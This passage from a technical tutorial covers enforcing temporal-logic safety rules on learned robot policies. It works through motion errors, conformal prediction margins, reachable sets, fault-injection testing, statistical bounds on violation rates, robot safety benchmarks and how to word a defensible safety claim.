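| 100 | 20 m | 10° | 2.0 m | 10 cm |
| 180 | 36 m | 13.4° | 4.9 m | 13 cm |

The 4.9 m figure greatly overstates the danger of entering a forbidden room, because the robot measures its position after every move and the next simulation starts from there. The second policy can also steer it back towards its route. Without these measurements, a simulated path that clears the bedroom by a metre would be a poor guide to where the robot would be after 180 steps.

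However, steering back takes time because each correcting turn uses up a move. The robot's smallest turn is 6°, and a heading that wanders by 1° per step takes about 40 steps on average to drift that far. The simulated robot never drifts, so the simulation includes no time for these turns.

### When no allowed action is left

In the earlier charger example, the robot was 5.8 m from its charger at step 120 and had 30 moves to get there, one more than it needed. Suppose the wheels slip on a rug and each move covers 0.19 m instead of 0.2 m. The check still passes after 20 moves, because the motion model predicts 0.2 m for each remaining move. After the 21st move, the robot has 1.81 m to go and nine moves left, which would cover only 1.80 m even at 0.2 m each. Every action therefore fails the check at step 141, although the simulation run before the start predicted that the robot would dock on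 time.

At this point the algorithm of Yüksel and Aksaray makes the robot follow the second policy, and their proof no longer applies. Here the robot would keep driving to the charger and arrive one step late. If a later measurement is more favourable and an action passes the check again, the proof can be applied again from that state.

The loss can spread to rules the robot could still keep. Because the check scores each action on the whole formula, every action fails once docking on time is impossible, even those that keep the robot out of the bedroom. Only the second policy's training then keeps the robot out. An engineer can avoid this by checking the formula's two parts separately, so the software still masks steps into the bedroom after the robot misses its deadline.

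The algorithm also returns control to the transformer policy when the formula's horizon ends, whether or not the robot has docked. A robot still on its way to the charger at step 160 would turn back to look for the alarm clock, possibly with an almost empty battery. A real system needs an instruction for this case, such as "continue to the charger".

Planning with pessimistic assumptions makes an empty set less likely. If the simulation assumes moves of 0.19 m, the robot needs 31 moves and has to leave at step 119. It then arrives on time as long as no move falls short by more than 5 percent. Assuming short moves is pessimistic for deadlines, but for a forbidden zone straight ahead the pessimistic assumption is a long move, so the software has to consider a range of outcomes for each action.

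### Between two checks and beyond the robot's centre

Even with a perfect motion model, checking only the predicted positions can miss a violation between them, as in the earlier example of the robot that cut the bedroom's corner. A 20 cm move can cross a forbidden cable duct 10 cm wide, starting and ending 5 cm clear of it. Checking a point every 2 cm along the move would catch this.

Turning raises a similar problem. Yüksel and Aksaray model their robot, a wheeled base with an arm, as a single point, which does not move when the robot turns. But if the arm reaches 0.5 m from the centre of the base, a 30° turn swings its tip through 26 cm. SafeDec's one-step check relies on turning on the spot as a safe action to avoid dead ends, and the arm can make that action unsafe. Enlarging every zone by 0.5 m would cover the arm in any direction, but it would also block ordinary doorways. Checking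 several points along the arm would keep the doorways open but take more computation.

Motors also take time to respond, which English and colleagues' motion model does not include. At 20 cm per second, a delay of 50 ms uses up their 1 cm margin.

### Learned models and feedback correction

When a robot arm handles unfamiliar objects, it may be impossible to write down the equations of motion, so a learned world model has to make the predictions. Such a model is most reliable in situations that resemble its training data. Zoellner and colleagues trained theirs on the same data as the policy it steers. The model is therefore likely to be unreliable in the same situations as the policy, whose mistakes it should catch.

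An and colleagues correct a world model during the run without retraining it. Their software maintains a running estimate $\bar{z}_t$ of the state the robot should have reached according to past predictions, and compares it with the observed state $z_t$. It adds a fraction $g$ of the difference to the next prediction. If $f$ is the original model,

$$e_t = z_t - \bar{z}_t, \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t) + g\,e_t, \qquad \bar{z}_{t+1} = \bar{z}_t + (\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_t).$$

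Suppose the model predicts 20 cm for every forward move, but the robot covers only 19 cm. With $g = 0.5$, the corrected predictions for the first four moves are 20, 19.5, 19.25 and 19.13 cm. An and colleagues prove that the error in the corrected prediction approaches zero if the original model's error stays bounded and settles to a constant value.

If the error is random at each step, the correction reacts to noise that will not recur. With $g = 0.5$ and independent errors, the correction makes the typical prediction error about 15 percent larger. This may partly explain why, in the simulated tests, feedback cut the mean squared prediction error by 48 percent when the lighting had changed, which affects a whole run, but by only 7 percent with sensor noise. On a real arm that started from unusual positions, feedback cut the error by 65 percent in one task and 76 percent in another. Together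 with a change to the guidance, it raised task success from 40 to 80 percent in the first task and from 20 to 70 percent in the second, in 20 trials each.

These gains are reductions in average error, measured in the units of a network's internal representation. They do not provide a safety margin, because enforcing a rule about a vase requires a limit on the largest error in centimetres. In a further test with a large pretrained model, the error from unfamiliar starting positions after correction was still 39 percent higher than the error from familiar ones before correction.

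### People and vehicles

A person's movement is harder to predict than a wheel's. Someone who walks at up to 1.4 m/s can be anywhere within 1.4 m of their present position after one second, and within 4.2 m after three. A robot that avoids this whole disc will rarely move in a busy corridor, so most systems predict the person's likely path and keep some distance from it.

One way to choose the distance is to copy human behaviour. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a shield that predicts five steps ahead for each candidate action and checks STL rules fitted to recorded data. The software derived rules such as "always keep at least 0.48 m clear" and "the time to collision with a pedestrian never falls below 0.42 s" from recordings of people steering a robot along sidewalks by remote control.

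Such thresholds describe what usually works, which can differ from what the robot can guarantee. If a robot moving at 1 m/s and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s approach each other head-on, a time to collision of 0.42 s means that they are 1 m apart. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1 s and 0.5 m to stop, and the pedestrian covers 1.4 m in that time, so the robot cannot avoid contact by braking. The threshold presumably worked in the recordings because pedestrians step aside too.

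### Conformal prediction: a margin from past errors

Conformal prediction turns recorded prediction errors into a margin with a stated probability, whatever the distribution of the errors. The engineer runs the predictor on $k$ recorded cases that were not part of its training, sorts the errors by size, and chooses an acceptable failure probability $\delta$. The margin $C$ is the $p$-th smallest error, where

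$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose an engineer has 19 recorded errors in predicting where a person will be one second later, and the four largest are 31, 36, 45 and 80 cm. For $\delta = 0.1$, $p$ is 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error, 45 cm. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all the errors. It exceeds 45 cm only if it ranks in the top two, and the probability of that is 10 percent. For $\delta = 0.05$, the margin rises to 80 cm. For $\delta = 0.01$, 19 cases are too few to give a finite margin, and the engineer needs at least 99.

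*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies this to whole formulas in two ways. The direct method predicts the rest of a trajectory, computes its robustness, and compares this with the robustness of the actual trajectory. The recorded differences give a margin $C$. If a new run's predicted robustness exceeds $C$, the run satisfies the formula with probability at least $1-\delta$.

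The indirect method puts a margin around the predicted position at each future step and takes the lowest robustness that any positions within those margins could produce. This shows which part of a formula is at risk, but it needs much more data because each margin may fail with a probability of only $\delta/H$ if all $H$ margins are to hold together with probability $1-\delta$.

In one experiment, Lindemann and colleagues predicted whether a simulated F-16 would stay above a minimum altitude for the next 200 steps, with $\delta = 0.05$. The indirect method therefore allowed the margin at each step a failure probability of only 0.025 percent. With 5,680 calibration runs, this made each margin the largest calibration error at that step ($p = 5,680$). The direct method used the 5,397th smallest difference as its margin, and the prediction stayed within it in 96 of 100 test runs.

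They also tested two controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane. The simulator was slow, so they had only 200 calibration runs per controller. With that many runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the indirect method can cover a horizon of only ten steps, so they used the direct method alone. For a rule limiting the car's distance from the centre of the lane, the direct margin held in 95 of 100 test runs with each controller. In one run, the monitor predicted that the car would satisfy the rule, but the car broke it.

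Researchers have since used such margins to control robots as well as to monitor them. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies them to planning around agents the robot cannot control. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety override takes control as soon as the lowest robustness within the conformal bounds is negative.

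The stated probability is an average over all situations. If 10 percent of the people in a building run and the predictor always fails for runners but never for walkers, a 90 percent margin achieves its stated coverage without protecting any runners. The probability also applies to a single prediction, so the chance of at least one failure grows over repeated encounters, as it does with sensor errors. When the margin fails, conformal prediction does not limit the size of the error.

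### When deployment differs from calibration

The calculation fails if the new cases come from a different distribution, for example because the engineer recorded adults in an office and the robot works in a school. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, demonstrate this with a simulated altitude signal. Increasing the standard deviation of the random noise from 3 feet during calibration to 3.5 feet in the test was enough to make the standard direct method miss its target of 80 percent coverage.

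Their remedy is a larger margin, based on an upper limit $\epsilon$ on how much the distribution can change. One measure of the change is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. With this measure, the robust method raises the quantile from $1-\delta$ to $1-\delta+\epsilon$, apart from a small correction for the number of runs. In the altitude example $\epsilon$ was 0.142, so the method used roughly the 94th percentile of the errors instead of the 80th and reached the target.

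If $\epsilon$ is as large as $\delta$, no finite margin is enough, which is a severe limit for safety rules. In a second experiment, a simulated arm picked up a box from a random place in a square 20 cm wide, and the test moved the square by 1 cm along both axes. The two squares overlap by 90 percent, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is almost 0.1. An engineer who knew only this distance could not get a finite margin for a failure probability of 5 percent. The prediction errors may change less than the starting positions, so Zhao and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ from the errors, using 800 runs from each setting. But an engineer who has 800 runs from the new setting could calibrate on those directly.

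The robot can cause the shift itself. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that people and other vehicles react to a robot, so changing its safety margin changes the behaviour used to calculate that margin. Suppose the required margin is 30 cm plus half the robot's current margin, because people move less predictably around a hesitant robot. Starting from no margin, repeated calibration gives 30, 45, 52.5 and 56.25 cm, and approaches 60 cm, where the required margin equals the current one. If each extra centimetre of margin raised the required margin by more than a centimetre, the process would never settle. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines repeated updates with a robust form of conformal prediction.

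Adding a conformal margin to a mask creates the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Lindemann and colleagues predict the future of a system whose controller stays the same. A mask compares several possible actions and changes what the robot does, so the engineer has to record the calibration runs with the mask on. A rule that software learned from recorded runs may also need adjusting. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) argues that both the learned formula and the decision threshold should adapt to deployment conditions.

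### Reachable sets and tubes

Worst-case methods avoid probabilities by assuming a firm limit on each error. Let $W$ be the set of all errors that can occur in one step. Starting from the measured state $X_0 = \{x_0\}$, software computes every state the robot could reach:

$$X_{k+1} = \{f(x,a_k) + w \;:\; x \in X_k,\; w \in W\}.$$

If none of these reachable sets touches the forbidden zone, the robot stays out of it for every combination of errors in $W$. This method is cautious because the sets include the case where all errors point the same way. With heading errors of up to 1° per step, the sideways error can reach 19 cm after ten moves and 1.6 m after 30. Random errors of that size give standard deviations of 7 and 34 cm.

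Tube methods keep the sets small by counting on the robot to correct itself. The planner computes a path without errors, and a simple controller steers the robot back towards it. If the controller removes a fraction $\kappa$ of the deviation $e$ at each step and new errors add at most $\bar{w}$, then

$$|e_{k+1}| \le (1-\kappa)\,|e_k| + \bar{w},$$

and a robot that starts on the path never strays further than $\bar{w}/\kappa$ from it. With $\bar{w} = 1$ cm and $\kappa = 0.5$, the tube has a radius of 2 cm however long the path is, so it is enough to enlarge each zone by 2 cm. This requires fine corrections. A policy that can only drive 20 cm or turn by at least 6° cannot make them, though the motor controller beneath it might.

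Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes all the states from which some controller can keep the robot safe against the worst possible errors. This set is the continuous counterpart of a shield's winning region, and the computation needed to find it grows just as quickly with each added state variable.

The guarantee is only as good as the set $W$. A patch of oil can cause more slip than anyone allowed for, just as an unusual person can invalidate a conformal margin. A worst-case limit is easiest to defend when it follows from physics and the time span is short, and for a robot among people the relevant span is the time it needs to stop. At speed $v$ and with braking $a$, a robot is at rest before a person walking towards it at speed $v_p$ can reach it if their distance is at least

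$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + v_p\,\frac{v}{a},$$

plus an allowance for delays. With $a = 1$ m/s² and $v_p = 1.4$ m/s, this is 1.9 m at a speed of 1 m/s, 0.83 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.38 m at 0.25 m/s. A robot that slows down near people can therefore keep this promise in a corridor without predicting where anyone will go. It cannot promise to stay 0.5 m away from everyone, because a person can always walk up to a robot that has stopped.

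## Testing the planner and wording the safety claim

Even a cautious promise, such as stopping before a walking person reaches the robot, depends on measured quantities like the braking rate and on software that may contain bugs, so testing has to cover both. It makes sense to test the formula first, because an error there invalidates every later result. The monitor comes next, then the whole system in simulation, then the same system with faults added, and finally the real robot.

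### The formula and the monitor

An engineer can test the formula before running any planner. People label recorded trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable, and the engineer compares their labels with the formula's results. The most useful recordings barely satisfy or barely violate the rule. For the household robot, these include a stay on the charger that begins at step 150, one that begins at step 151, one that ends a step too early, and a path that clips the bedroom's corner. If deleting a clause from the formula changes none of the results, the recordings don't test that clause.

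*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that does much of this work in nine simulation environments. Before a run, the tool checks that every object and signal named in the formula exists in the scene. It can then replay a recorded demonstration and log the robustness at every step. Its temporal operators apply to past steps, so $G_{[0,10]}$ covers the last 10 steps instead of the next 10. The household formula therefore gives the intended verdict only at step 160. At step 200, it would cover a different part of the run.

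Recordings can also show that a rule doesn't suit the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied STL rules to 22,500 simulated runs of 24 VLAs. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. Either the task can't be done without the forbidden contact, or the rule is too strict. Another 17 runs broke a rule in their first frame, 12 of them because of a single faulty starting scene.

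Adding a rule takes little effort if the recordings contain the right signals. Fan and colleagues wrote a new limit on twisting loads and evaluated it, along with all the existing rules, on 600 recorded runs in 1.3 seconds. They left it out of the scores because they had taken the threshold from a limit for single joints and could not justify it for contact loads.

To test the monitor, the engineer feeds it the same recordings one sample at a time and compares its final verdict with the output of a program that checks the whole trajectory at once. The engineer should also delay some samples and drop others. The sampling rate matters too, because in the tabletop runs of Fan and colleagues, the longest stretch above a force limit typically lasted a single control step. A monitor that read every fifth step would miss about four in five such violations. Monitors that work on images need the same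 test. The embedding-based monitor of Kapoor and colleagues correctly identified the order of the task's phases in four of five real-robot recordings, but five recordings are too few to estimate its error rate well.

### Simulation, then one fault at a time

The engineer first tests the whole system with perfect sensors and an exact motion model. If the method has a hard guarantee, even one violation in this test points to a bug or a mistake in the proof. Random starting positions rarely produce the hard cases, so the engineer should add them deliberately. Li and Zhao, for example, test their generated controllers on a library that includes tight deadlines and complex obstacle layouts.

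The next tests add faults. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) introduces them in five places: the camera images, the instruction, the robot's measurement of its own state, the actions and the surroundings. Each test contains one fault at one of three strengths and keeps the task and random seed unchanged, which makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause. For actions, *RobustVLA* (2025) includes uniform noise, Gaussian noise and a constant bias that represents a lasting fault, such as a worn wheel.

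An injected fault tests a policy only if it takes effect. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two policies by injecting eight types of fault, such as hiding the target object, changing its friction or delaying one arm's commands. They checked in each run whether the fault had occurred, and obtained valid evidence for only 63 of the 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule.

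Timing faults are easy to misrepresent in simulation. Tian and colleagues measure delays in calls to the policy rather than in seconds, and a simulator that pauses during computation cannot show the effects of a slow check. A test of a 100 ms limit has to keep the simulated robot moving while the software runs, preferably on the computer that the real robot will carry.

The table shows what typical faults would look like in the household robot's logs.

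| Fault | Sign in the logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Measured position shifted by 10 cm | Robustness is positive for the measured path but negative for the true one | The margin is smaller than the sensor error |
| Every move 5 percent too short | The allowed set becomes empty before the deadline | The motion model is too optimistic |
| Check delayed by 150 ms | The approval arrives after its command was due | The time limit is too tight or the computer too slow |
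| Instruction that conflicts with the rule | The backup controller acts often, or the policy gives allowed actions very little probability | The policy and the rule want different things |

The first of these is the most dangerous, since a log containing only measured positions would show no violations. In simulation, the software can also record the true positions. Under the two assumptions of Yüksel and Aksaray, the allowed set cannot become empty, so an empty set shows that an assumption failed, even if the robot then keeps the rule by luck. Frequent fallback doesn't violate the formula, but if the backup controller was in control most of the time, a perfect satisfaction rate is little evidence of how the transformer behaves under the rule.

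Faults that are harmless on their own can cause a violation together. Suppose the robot is 5.8 m from its charger, needs 29 moves of 0.2 m to reach it, and always sets off when it calculates that it has two moves to spare. If its position estimate is 30 cm too close to the charger until it sees a marker there, it leaves with 30 moves left and arrives in time. If instead every move covers only 0.19 m, it needs 31 moves and leaves with 31 left. With both faults, it needs 31 moves but has only 30. Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical, but testing pairs is more manageable because five faults have only ten pairs.

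### What a perfect score proves

If the true violation rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 200 runs, this gives 1.5 percent. If a few runs break the rule, an exact binomial calculation gives an interval. The table expresses both in terms of missions.

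| Test result | 95 percent bound or interval | Violations per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 50 | At most 5.8% | Up to 58 |
| 0 in 200 | At most 1.5% | Up to 15 |
| 2 in 50 | 0.5 to 14% | 5 to 137 |
| 0 in 3,000 | At most 0.1% | Up to 1 |

The third row shows the result that Zoellner and colleagues obtained with guidance. It is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from five to more than a hundred per thousand missions. The upper limit also depends on which interval a paper uses. Fan and colleagues use the two-sided Wilson interval, which would give an upper limit of 1.9 percent for 200 runs without a failure.

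All these figures assume independent runs drawn from the conditions the robot will meet. Suppose 200 runs consist of 20 in each of ten houses, and the house determines whether the robot breaks the rule. There are only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises to 26 percent. Two hundred runs in one house, like those in each of Yüksel and Aksaray's configurations, give no statistical information about other houses. If the engineer changes the software after a violation, the earlier runs no longer count.

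The 1.5 percent bound, unlike a proof, needs no motion model, but it applies only to conditions like those tested. Runs in a simulator that shares the proof's motion model do not test how well that model fits the real robot.

### Why both rates belong in the report

A robot that never moves keeps every avoidance rule, provided it starts in a permitted place. Real evaluations show similar results. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 49 manipulation tasks with extra rules. On the tasks that combine several kinds of rule, a small VLA called SmolVLA and the researchers' own system each broke a rule in 14 percent of runs, but SmolVLA completed none of those tasks, while the researchers' system completed 86 percent. Nguyen and colleagues show a navigation episode in which the unmodified policy accumulated a safety cost of 23 and failed. A decoder based only on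 local safety cut the cost to 3 by ending the episode early, which also left the task unfinished.

Separate rates for keeping the rules and completing the task don't show how often a robot did both. A report should therefore give the number of runs with each of the four possible outcomes, as *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) does. In the tabletop tests of *SafeVLA-Bench*, OpenVLA-7B kept the rules in 77.4 percent of runs and π0.5 in 77.6 percent, but OpenVLA-7B both kept the rules and completed the task in 58.6 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for π0.5.

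### What the benchmarks cover

*SafeVLA-Bench* is useful because it scores existing tasks without changing them. Its eight families of rules limit contact forces, joint torque, the tilt and slipping of a held object, the movement of other objects and collisions of the arm with itself. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt rule is off when the task is to put a bottle into a wine rack. All 15 tabletop policies with task success above 90 percent broke a rule in 18 to 28 percent of runs. Five policies tested on the same kitchen scenes had task success rates from 43 to 82 percent, but each kept the rules in close to 50 percent of runs.

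The rules all have the form "always", so the benchmark does not cover deadlines or visiting orders. The scenes contain no people. Contact forces are only as accurate as the simulator, which smooths out brief impacts. The absolute violation rates depend on the chosen thresholds. Fan and colleagues also score runs after they finish, so their results cannot show whether an enforcement method would have acted in time.

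The benchmark of Torshizi and colleagues fills part of the gap by including waiting times, deadlines and ordering rules. SmolVLA completed none of the tasks with timing rules while obeying those rules. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) automatically generates new safety-critical scenes, which makes it harder for a policy to succeed by memorising the layout. Tests often leave out perception. For example, Torshizi and colleagues, like English and colleagues, took object positions from the simulator. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists many more benchmarks that run in simulation, including VLA-Arena and LIBERO-PRO.

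### Trials on real robots

No hardware trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have enforced a temporal-logic formula with deadlines or visiting orders directly on the actions of a transformer policy. Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec in simulated houses, and the look-ahead and the guided diffusion policy have also run only in simulation. The hardware results address related problems. Several groups have checked a language model's written plan on a real robot and left the motion to a conventional controller, and others have corrected a learned policy's movements to avoid collisions. Manganaris and colleagues describe monitors that stop a policy when they detect an error, and some of these monitors have worked on real one-armed and two-armed robots.

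*STeP* comes closest. GPT-5.4 translates the instruction into an STL formula, and a predictive controller moves a real UR3e arm while trying to increase the formula's robustness. In all four task categories, the arm completed more runs without breaking a rule than a version without STL did, by up to 45 percentage points. However, the controller uses a hand-written motion model instead of a transformer, and robustness is only one term in its objective function, so the formula acts as a preference. The controller also plans only 1.6 seconds ahead, so distant deadlines have little influence.

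In a small hardware pilot in *SafeVLA-Bench*, SmolVLA made 40 attempts to put packages into a box with a low-cost arm. It succeeded in 26, but in four of these the package slipped or fell from the gripper and still ended up in the box. The 95 percent interval for the share of successes that were unsafe runs from 4 to 35 percent. One of the researchers judged the runs from video because the arm has no force sensors. Of the nine signals the full rule set needs, three are available on standard robot arms, five require calibration, and one, the movement of other objects, requires additional sensors.

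In a first trial, the forbidden zone can be a taped area with nothing fragile in it. A person can supervise the robot while the software only logs the actions it would have masked. The software can then enforce the rule at low speed. A separate tracking system should measure the robot's true position. The most valuable data are the slip per move, the position error and the running time of each check, because the proof assumes limits on all three. If any of them exceeds its limit, that is evidence against the safety claim, even if the robot obeyed the rule.

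### What safety standards expect

Functional-safety standards deal with control systems whose failure could injure someone. IEC 61508, the general standard, and ISO 13849-1, which covers machinery, require the manufacturer to assess the hazards, specify each safety function and show by analysis and testing that the design delivers it. The required reliability depends on the risk. At performance level d in ISO 13849-1, a common level for industrial robots, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour.

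Testing alone could hardly show this, because it would take about three million hours (340 years) without a failure. The failure-rate figure mainly concerns hardware faults, for which engineers can use the known failure rates of components. For software, the standards ask for evidence of how developers specified, wrote and verified it. Such evidence is hard to produce for a transformer with billions of parameters, but much easier for an emergency stop or the small program that sends a stored plan when a check is late. This is another reason to keep that program separate.

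A benchmark score cannot replace this work. Fan and colleagues took their 200-newton contact limit from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, but they present it as a stand-in for use in simulation, not as a certification threshold.

### Two versions of the same claim

The two statements below describe an invented version of the household robot whose check includes margins for sensor and motion errors. An overstated claim might read:

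> The robot is guaranteed to be safe. It never enters the bedroom and always reaches its charger on time, as 200 flawless test runs confirm.

This leaves out every condition of the proof and treats the test runs as if they confirmed them. A claim that the evidence could support is longer:

> In the mapped flat, with the furniture in place and nobody else present, the robot's base satisfies $F_{[0,150]}G_{[0,10]}\,\text{Charger} \wedge G_{[0,160]}\,\neg\text{Bedroom}$ whenever the simulation before departure succeeds. The proof assumes that the laser scanner's position estimate is within 5 cm of the true position and that each move ends within 2 cm and 1° of the unicycle model's prediction. The check on each decision allows for every error within these limits and must finish within 80 ms. If it is late, a backup controller on a separate processor takes over, and the proof still holds. If no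 action passes the check, an assumption has failed, and the same controller takes over without a guarantee. In 200 independent simulated runs with errors inside these limits, the robot never violated the formula (95 percent upper bound on the violation rate of 1.5 percent) and found the alarm clock 164 times. The claim ends at step 160 and does not cover the robot's arm.
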